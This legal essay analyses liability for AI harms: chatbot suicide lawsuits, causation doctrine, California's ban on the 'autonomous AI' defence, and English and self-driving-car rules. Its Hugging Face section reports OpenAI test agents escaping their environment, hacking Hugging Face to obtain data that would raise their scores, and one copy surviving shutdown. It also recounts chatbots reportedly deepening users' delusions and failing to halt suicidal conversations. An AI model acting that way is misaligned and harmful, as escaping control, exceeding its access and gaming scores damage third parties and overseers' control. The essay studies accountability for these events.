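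Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim. Conway let most of the suit continue in May 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025).

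Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway therefore allowed the product claims only as far as they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check ages, that users couldn't exclude indecent content, and that the characters imitated people, including their stutters and the dots that show someone is typing. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects. This is a generous version of the but-for test, because an ordinary feature such as the text box would also pass it.

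The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the companies could invoke their users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She later refused to let the companies appeal early.

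Google was in the case because the founders of Character Technologies had developed an earlier model there. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. Conway said Google wouldn't be liable if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and later supplied computing services tailored to the start-up, and these allegations kept Google in the case.

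In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia therefore never had to prove her allegations, and the best-known American ruling on chatbots as products is still one trial judge's preliminary decision.

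### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his family.

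In February 2026 an order of the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined the Raines' suit with eleven others. Some of the plaintiffs are bereaved families, and others say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product, so handling them separately would waste effort and risk inconsistent rulings. OpenAI agreed, but the Raines objected. The order halted all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

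By December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California judges have disagreed about the same question for social media. In 2023 a state judge held that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge assessed the platforms' features individually and treated some as products.

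Even a ruling from Schulman wouldn't settle the matter for other courts. In a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for related litigation in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. State and federal courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

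### What makes a design defective

California has used two tests for design defects since a 1978 decision about a loader that tipped over. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It suits them because jurors don't need an expert to know that parents don't expect a homework helper to discuss suicide with their son for months. But California's Supreme Court limits the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI can argue that the design of a language model is too technical for that.

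The second test weighs risks against benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, the plaintiff only has to show that the design contributed to the harm, and then the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In many other states, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which requires experts and access to the company's records.

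According to National Law Review, this analysis may not fit language models, because nobody wrote a particular line of code that produced a particular answer. But a family does not have to propose a better line of code. Most of the safer designs at issue are features a company could add around the model, such as an age check or a rule that ends a conversation. Experts can test these without knowing why the model produced a particular answer.

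How much a safeguard harms users depends heavily on its details. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide in a given week. Suppose 1,000 of them are in immediate danger, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 900 people in danger and about 12,000 who were not. Showing all of them a crisis line number would do little harm, so a company that didn't would struggle to justify its design. Sending the police to all of them would be much harder to defend, and some people would stop confiding in anyone. A jury might reasonably find showing the number necessary and sending the police excessive.

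The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability could discourage companies from offering AI systems that do more good than harm. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI can try to prove that its product does more good than harm. His objection is stronger against the consumer-expectation test, under which a company can lose without anyone weighing how its product benefited everyone else.

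A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger. The family must then show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, a claim fails if the victim didn't read the warnings that came with the product or already knew about the danger. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway held that she didn't need to allege a history of heeding warnings. Garcia's statement is weak evidence, because almost any grieving parent would sincerely say the same. Still, a warning to a parent is more likely to work than one to a teenager who is already attached to the chatbot.

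### Whether the chatbot made the difference

A suicide usually has several causes, whereas nobody doubts that an overdose killed the patient in the clinic example. Many of the people in these cases were already at risk. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. Sewell Setzer's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media because nobody had told the therapist about Character.AI.

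A victim's vulnerability doesn't defeat a claim, because a defendant is liable for the full harm even if a less vulnerable person would have suffered less. A driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for all the fractures. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He can seek damages for the worsening of a condition he already had. A family suing over a death has a harder task, because under the but-for test it must show that the person would probably have lived otherwise.

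The test can work badly here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a large group of teenagers with similar histories, 20 would die in a year without a chatbot, and 30 die with one. The chatbot caused ten deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular death is only one in three. If statistics were the only evidence, all 30 families would lose. With 50 deaths instead of 30, the chance would be 60 percent, so all 50 families would win and the company would pay for 20 deaths it didn't cause. In 1995 a federal court applying California law required families who blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects to show this kind of doubling of the risk.

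Chatbot cases have better individual evidence than drug cases because the company usually has a record of every message, but that record can support both sides. Sewell Setzer once told his character that he would keep living to get back to her. Garcia's lawyers could present that as proof of a dangerous dependence, and the company's lawyers could say that the character had given him a reason to stay alive. Engineers can replay a conversation to see how a safer chatbot would have answered, but this doesn't show how Setzer would have reacted.

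How hard the causal question is depends on which defect the family chooses:

| Alleged defect | What a jury would have to believe |
|---|---|
| No age check | The app would have kept the child out, and he wouldn't have found another that was just as harmful |
| Human mannerisms | He would have become less attached to a plainer chatbot |
| A tendency to agree with the user | Disagreement would have changed his mind, and he wouldn't simply have left |
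| No alert when a user is in danger | Someone would have received the alert in time and been able to help |

The age check is the easiest, because a child without an account can't have the conversation. It doesn't help an adult's family, which must rely on one of the other three.

### California's substantial-factor test

Jurors in California decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The state's Supreme Court dropped the phrase "proximate cause" from jury instructions in 1991, in a case about a 12-year-old who drowned on a trip with another family. The jury had found that the adults were negligent but that their negligence wasn't a proximate cause of his death, and the court thought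 the wording had probably misled the jurors into looking for whatever came last.

This is closer to the but-for test in law than it sounds, though jurors may well apply it as a much looser one. The standard instruction includes an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave this out mainly when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as with the merging fires. OpenAI will presumably ask for that sentence in every case. If Schulman includes it, a family will have to persuade the jury that the person would probably have lived. Without it, jurors could find for the family because they think months of such conversations must have contributed something.

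### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which control the people in their custody. Florida courts mainly consider whether the defendant owed the person a duty. Conway found no authority for Garcia's theory that a company controls its users because it controls its app. She relied instead on the broader principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care. She held that releasing the app had created such a risk.

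California's case law is less favourable to families who claim negligence. In 1960 an appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable for a suicide only if the negligence left the victim unable to resist the impulse. If the victim understood the act and could have controlled it, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man who had confided in them, and OpenAI could usefully compare its position to theirs. Under the 1960 decision, families have less to prove if the defendant meant to cause serious distress, because the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide. Perhaps for this reason, the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct.

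Under the rule about irresistible impulses, the result depends on the state of mind of someone who can no longer testify. The rule also fits badly with claims about missing safeguards. Safeguards against suicide are meant to protect people who might kill themselves, so if their suicide always broke the chain of causation, a company could leave the safeguards out and never pay damages. Courts that ask only whether the suicide was foreseeable avoid this problem. A company whose software had flagged the user's messages hundreds of times has a weak argument that the suicide was unforeseeable.

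The defence that a company could not have foreseen the harm may be stronger when a user attacks somebody else. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A person who intends a crime has a reason to hide it from the chatbot, while many of the people in the suicide cases said plainly what they were thinking.

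### The argument that the user misused the product

When OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, it argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from using the chatbot for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

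A user's breach of the terms of use doesn't give OpenAI a full defence. In California, a manufacturer escapes liability for misuse only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Teenagers often use websites without permission. OpenAI would also have to explain why it banned using ChatGPT for self-harm if it couldn't foresee that use.

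The 100 referrals are a better argument because they are evidence about the design. They suggest that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked as intended. The Raines can reply that a safeguard is poor if it repeats the same advice 100 times while the conversation continues. Even foreseeable misuse can reduce an award, because California jurors can assign a percentage of the fault for the death to the user, in this case a 16-year-old.

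### How a jury decided K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury faced similar causal questions in a case about social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. She had developed depression and a distorted view of her body. As Hilbert explains, a federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but the judge held that it didn't protect their own design choices, such as beauty filters.

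The jury found against both companies. *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), from the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, records that jurors found Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram. They also found that Meta had failed to warn of the danger, and that each of these failures was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. They reached the same findings for YouTube. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from Google, and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

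K.G.M. herself said that social media had *exacerbated* her problems (Fortune, 2026). Jurors didn't have to decide what share of her depression came from the apps, or which feature did the damage. On the form, they could divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube, in percentages that had to add up to 100. The form didn't include her family, or TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued but which had settled before the trial. Jurors who thought that other things had contributed could allow for them only in the amount of damages.

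The jury deliberated for about 43 hours over nine days and split ten to two, according to MLex, when nine votes were enough. The law firm Pearl Cohen (2026) noted that both companies planned to appeal. They may argue that the evidence was too weak to show that particular design features had harmed the plaintiff, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But about 2,000 similar suits were pending, and the verdict helps the lawyers in all of them estimate what a settlement is worth.

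The verdict also suggests that whether ChatGPT is a product may matter less than OpenAI hopes. The K.G.M. jurors answered questions only about negligence and warnings, not strict product liability. If Schulman decided that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still bring negligence and warning claims. They would lose California's rule that makes the manufacturer prove the benefits of its design, and they would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. But they could still win, as K.G.M. did. However, K.G.M. was able to tell the jury how the apps had affected her, while the families of people who died have only transcripts and the memories of others.

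### What product law simplifies

Under product law, families don't have to investigate how a model came to behave as it did. The Raines are suing over the finished product, so they don't have to find the web pages that shaped ChatGPT's writing or the engineer who adjusted its tone. The supply chain in their case is also unusually simple, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer. It trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and runs the app. Megan Garcia sued two companies, and the judge took several pages to explain why Google might be liable for a product it didn't sell.

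Every other chatbot maker can also learn what to fix from a finding that an app didn't check ages. Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended chats after the first lawsuits, before any court had found it liable. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators probably contributed, so tort law can't take all the credit, but the change is the sort of precaution the plaintiffs in these suits demand.

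Connecting the design to the death remains difficult. Conway's distinction between an app's features and its words is particularly hard to apply to chatbots, because they affect people almost entirely through words. A tendency to flatter users is a design choice, but lawyers can show it to a jury only by reading out what the chatbot wrote. If an appeals court regarded those words as protected speech, families could be limited to claims about features unrelated to content, such as age checks.

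Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that a defendant may eventually win on the law and still have to hand over its internal tests, suffer damage to its reputation, and face pressure to settle because verdicts are hard to predict. The pressure to settle gives companies some reason to be careful, but they may settle to avoid a trial whether their safeguards are good or poor.

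### Suits that don't need a cause of death

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicides and dangerous medical advice as examples. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

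A claim of deception avoids most of the dispute over causation. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for example, applies whether or not a false statement misled or harmed anyone, and allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A state using such a law must prove that OpenAI misrepresented the safety of its chatbot, which it can do with advertisements and internal documents, but it doesn't have to prove that a particular teenager would otherwise have lived.

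The penalty depends on what the company said and how often, so it may bear little relation to the harm. A company could also reduce its potential penalties by making fewer promises instead of making its chatbot safer. The attorneys general share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but they filed separate cases. Together with Florida's suit, these cases will put many of the same claims before nine state courts, which could rule differently. Any civil penalties would normally go to the states, so the families would still have to prove their own cases to receive compensation.

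## California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously

In the suicide cases, OpenAI has responded partly by pointing to what the user did. A company could also argue that the AI acted on its own and that nobody who built or ran it caused the harm. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

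Two groups that campaign for children's safety sponsored the bill, AB 316, and the state Assembly passed it by 70 votes to 1, according to the state Senate's floor analysis. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the bill's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. A spam filter probably qualifies, so lawyers will seldom gain much by disputing whether a system is AI. The section covers all three firms in the clinic example because one developed the model, another modified it by fine-tuning and the clinic used it.

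The defence was already weak before California banned it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. Californian courts would probably have done the same, because people there were already liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it examined the bill. But a defendant might compare an agent that works for days without supervision to a human wrongdoer whose free choice breaks the chain of causation, and some jurors might agree. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* reports that some developers had tried to use the defence.

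If the defence had succeeded, it would have rewarded companies for removing human supervision. Suppose a company's agent makes payments for customers. Reviewers who approve each payment cost $2 million a year and reduce the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. A company that had to pay for all the harm would keep the reviewers, because its total expected cost would be $3 million with them and $5 million without them. If it could escape liability whenever the agent had acted without approval, it would save money by dismissing the reviewers, and its customers would bear the $5 million in expected harm.

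### What a defendant can still argue

The section leaves defendants free to use any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to present evidence about the fault of any other person or entity. Senators had amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it would affect. Applied to the clinic's chatbot, the result looks like this:

| What a firm might argue | Does the section allow it? |
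|---|---|
| The chatbot chose the dose by itself, so no firm caused the death | No |
| The patient would have taken that dose without the chatbot's advice | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the model would confuse weekly and daily drugs | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Another firm never checked its leaflets, or wrote a reckless instruction | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

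Each firm can therefore still blame the other two. Unlike the European presumptions, the section doesn't shift any of the family's burden of proof to the firms. It only stops them from escaping liability by blaming the chatbot, which can't pay damages. The firms presumably can't ask jurors to assign it part of the fault either, since it is neither a person nor an entity, but jurors may blame it anyway.

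The section makes trials only slightly cheaper. The court does not have to hear arguments about how autonomous the chatbot was, but it can still admit, and usually needs, expensive evidence about what each firm did and what difference that made. The section's main value is that it prevents one kind of wrong outcome, in which a careless firm pays nothing because its product seemed to act autonomously.

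Judges will have trouble distinguishing the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously from the permitted argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do. A skilled lawyer can suggest the first while making the second. But a company that claims it couldn't have foreseen what happened can be questioned about what it knew, and the other side can ask for its test results, records of earlier incidents and internal warnings. A defence based purely on autonomy would have avoided those questions.

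As with the European defence for undiscoverable defects, the outcome depends largely on whether the court considers the particular act or the general tendency. Developers will find it harder to call the tendency unforeseeable as they publish more about how their agents misbehave in tests.

### The suit over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

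On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the hack of Hugging Face. It alleges that roughly 700 agents took part (ABC News, 2026, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by AI systems that escaped its control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, citing CNBC).

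LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, including some that the plaintiff couldn't sue under directly. LASST alleges that OpenAI breached the state's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue for damages under that statute, and LASST is neither. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST also argues that OpenAI behaved unfairly by making others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, including running the tests with some cyber safeguards switched off.

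According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites section 1714.46 to pre-empt the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the agents. In a statement that Constantin quotes, OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

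The section bars a defence, but LASST must still prove its claim, and the computer crime statute requires knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. OpenAI can reply that no employee knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

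Denying that anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge LASST has to prove is probably not the forbidden defence, because it is different from saying that the AI caused the harm alone. If a court treated the two as the same, every unauthorised act by an agent would become a knowing act by its developer. Lawmakers who took care to preserve evidence about foreseeability are unlikely to have wanted that. LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", but the section doesn't address whether a company knows what its software in some sense knows.

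The unfairness claim may be easier to win because it doesn't depend on the computer crime statute, which requires knowledge. LASST could focus on what OpenAI did before the breach, when the company could still have stopped the tests.

LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI and its agents to access other people's computers without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he wants "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. An injunction could do this if OpenAI broke it, since judges can punish companies that disobey their orders. But the proposed order would forbid "knowingly" accessing systems, so a later hearing could depend on the same question about knowledge.

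### Whether LASST can sue at all

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Hugging Face would easily qualify. LASST wasn't hacked, but alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach.

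California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna. The court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it would have spent them even if it weren't preparing a lawsuit. LASST spent fewer hours, but the court didn't set a minimum.

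OpenAI's better argument is that LASST exists to brief people about dangerous technology, so responding to an AI accident was part of its usual work and didn't divert it. The US Supreme Court was sympathetic to that kind of objection in 2024, when it held that a group can't "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against a policy. But that decision applies to federal courts, and LASST sued in a state court, where the Californian precedent matters more.

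If LASST fails this test, a judge can dismiss the case without interpreting section 1714.46. Even if LASST passes, OpenAI could argue that the section doesn't stop it from blaming the agents for what happened to Hugging Face. The section applies when the AI allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is a few weeks of diverted work.

Hugging Face would be a much better plaintiff for testing the ban. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded $100 million and the agents' detailed activity records from OpenAI, but had not sued when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared that summer. In a suit for damages, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents had acted autonomously. It could still argue that it hadn't foreseen the attack, or that the award should be smaller because Hugging Face's security had been poor. LASST's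 case doesn't raise these questions because LASST isn't asking the court to decide who should bear the loss.

### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran the tests

News reports commonly described the agents as "rogue", as in NPR's headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar objected to the word in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (November 2026). They argue that an AI model has no independent intentions, and that its outputs result from processes and decisions people are responsible for. Investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may end up writing the company's defence, because the breach will look like a strange new event that nobody could have prevented.

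They list dates instead. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw that agents had gained forbidden access to the internet, but did not shut anything down. After a security alert on 27 June, staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. A more serious alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the breach of Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, but on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found a last copy still running.

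This list is very useful as an account of legal causation. If OpenAI had kept the tests switched off after 5 July, these agents would not have broken into Hugging Face on 10 July. The decision to resume was therefore a but-for cause, and a court can establish that from emails and alerts without examining the inside of a model. It can also compare the cost of a few weeks' delay with the harm that OpenAI should have expected, as the Hand formula requires. Other laboratories can learn from this finding that if agents get out, they should not restart the test until they know the agents can't do it again.

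The last part of that advice is also the best reply to Nguyen and colleagues. OpenAI tried to repair the environment before it resumed the tests, but the repairs failed, probably because it didn't understand well enough what its agents were trying to do or what they would try next. According to LASST's complaint, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get data that would improve their scores. If so, supervising one test better wouldn't remove the tendency to do such things, which might reappear in a customer's systems where nobody was watching for it. Developers would need to change how they train and reward such agents, and to do that they must learn why these ones behaved as they did.

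Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI could evidently switch the agents off, but its attempt to contain them while they kept running failed. A company that can control a system only by switching it off has a stronger duty to do so promptly. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion about management more than their objection to the word "rogue".

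Nguyen and colleagues are right about the gaps in the public record. Much of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own report and one by METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had been. Outsiders therefore have more independent evidence about the agents than about the managers. Nguyen and colleagues also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes.

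But investigating the agents' behaviour hasn't protected OpenAI so far. LASST drew much of its complaint from those two reports and used them to argue that OpenAI had known enough to stop. In Law360's headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the word "rogue" counts against the company, because a company that knows its agents are out of control has a poor excuse for letting them continue. Critics of the word fear that it will excuse companies instead. The greater danger may be that OpenAI publishes less next time. Air accident investigations reduce that danger with rules that keep investigators' conclusions out of court, but no such rule protected these reports.

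Some of OpenAI's opponents emphasise autonomy even more than the company does. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, whose lawyers include Whitmer, ask a San Francisco court to restrain five leading AI developers. They describe thousands of incidents in which AI models reportedly acted without human intervention, and argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems. The plaintiffs cite this autonomy as the reason the companies are at fault. Section 1714.46 doesn't prevent that argument, because it restricts only defendants.

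The two approaches suit different remedies. If the mistake was restarting a test after an alert, a developer can prevent the next breach by changing its procedures. But if nobody can control such agents, no ordinary precaution would have been enough, and the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that building them was wrong. That asks much more of the judge and returns to the question about levels of activity, which Weil thinks negligence law handles badly.

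### English law without a special rule

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement on accidental harm from AI in July 2026. It concluded that English courts can manage with existing law. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement's central point is that an AI system is not a legal person, so a claimant has to look for a person or company that broke a contract or was careless.

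This makes it hard to blame the machine in England too, even though no statute forbids it. But it also means that nobody is automatically liable for what an AI does, the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. LASST asserts in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", but in England it would have to show what OpenAI itself did wrong. Section 1714.46 doesn't create automatic liability either.

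The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in a supply chain, and negligence to apply where there is no contract. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a company that builds a specialised tool may owe a duty to the people the tool affects if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe a duty for uses it couldn't foresee or that nobody had tested enough. In the clinic case, this would point the family towards claims against the fine-tuning firm and the clinic. They couldn't rely on strict product liability, because the British statute generally applies to AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission plans to review how that statute treats software.

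The but-for test still applies, and the Taskforce suggests ways to make it workable. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. If a company failed to keep records that would have settled the question, a judge can draw inferences in the victim's favour. Like the European presumptions, this gives companies a reason to keep logs, though a judge must decide in each case how much weight to give the missing evidence.

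When proof is systematically impossible, a court might go further and follow *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists couldn't show whose fibres had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. The reasoning is similar to the California court's in the DES case, and it would help a patient harmed by one of several bad data sources. Courts have so far confined it to personal injury, so it wouldn't help a hacked company unless they extended it.

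The Taskforce is less confident about the most autonomous systems, and accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for them without developing the law. Section 1714.46 would remove one obstacle there, but it wouldn't specify how carefully a laboratory must supervise 700 agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

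English law may already have a simpler rule for hospitals. The Taskforce notes that a National Health Service trust might be liable to a patient harmed by a fault in a company's diagnostic tool, even if the trust had taken every reasonable step. The trust could then claim a contribution from the developer. The patient would not have to find out which company made the mistake. The trust, which chose the tool and signed the contract, would have a reason to find out.

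## Naming a responsible person in advance: self-driving cars and AI agents

In the English hospital example, the patient knows whom to sue before anyone works out which company made the mistake. British lawmakers have planned something similar for self-driving cars. Before a car goes on the road, the government will name the company that answers for how it drives. That company is a *designated responsible person*, meaning a person or company named in advance as answerable for a system, whatever the cause of a later harm.

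### Who answers for a self-driving car

A human driver steers, obeys the rules of the road, looks after the car and carries insurance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides most of these jobs among different parties. The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. Every authorisation must name an "authorised self-driving entity", most likely the manufacturer or the software developer, which must ensure the car continues to meet this test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and a public register will show its name. The transport secretary may suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic offence by the car, and may suspend it while officials investigate a suspected one.

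Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if it speeds or jumps a red light. She must still be sober, hold a licence, pay tolls and not leave the car parked illegally. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't.

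A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator will also keep the vehicle roadworthy and respond to breakdowns.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims first and then tries to recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable.

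### One crash under the British rules

Suppose a woman reads a novel while her car drives itself along a motorway. The software misreads temporary lane markings at roadworks, and the car drifts sideways and hits a motorcyclist, whose losses come to £600,000.

The motorcyclist claims from the car's insurer. He has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while it was driving itself, but not that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. If he was speeding and a court considers him 20 percent to blame, he receives £480,000. The woman can claim for her own injuries too, which a driver who causes a crash normally can't do under compulsory motor insurance. The 2018 Act doesn't define "caused", so courts may have to decide whether a self-driving car caused an accident if it braked correctly and somebody ran into the back of it.

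The insurer can't use the policy's terms to avoid paying the motorcyclist. If the woman had ignored a software update that she should have known was critical for safety, the insurer would still pay him but could recover the money from her if the policy allowed. The policy could also exclude her own injuries.

Next, the insurer looks for someone to reimburse it. Anyone who was liable to the motorcyclist is now liable to the insurer, which must prove what he would have had to prove. It might argue that the roadworks contractor laid out the markings carelessly, or that the car was defective, since British product liability covers software built into a physical product. Nuclear channelling usually protects suppliers from such claims, but suppliers of self-driving cars can still face them.

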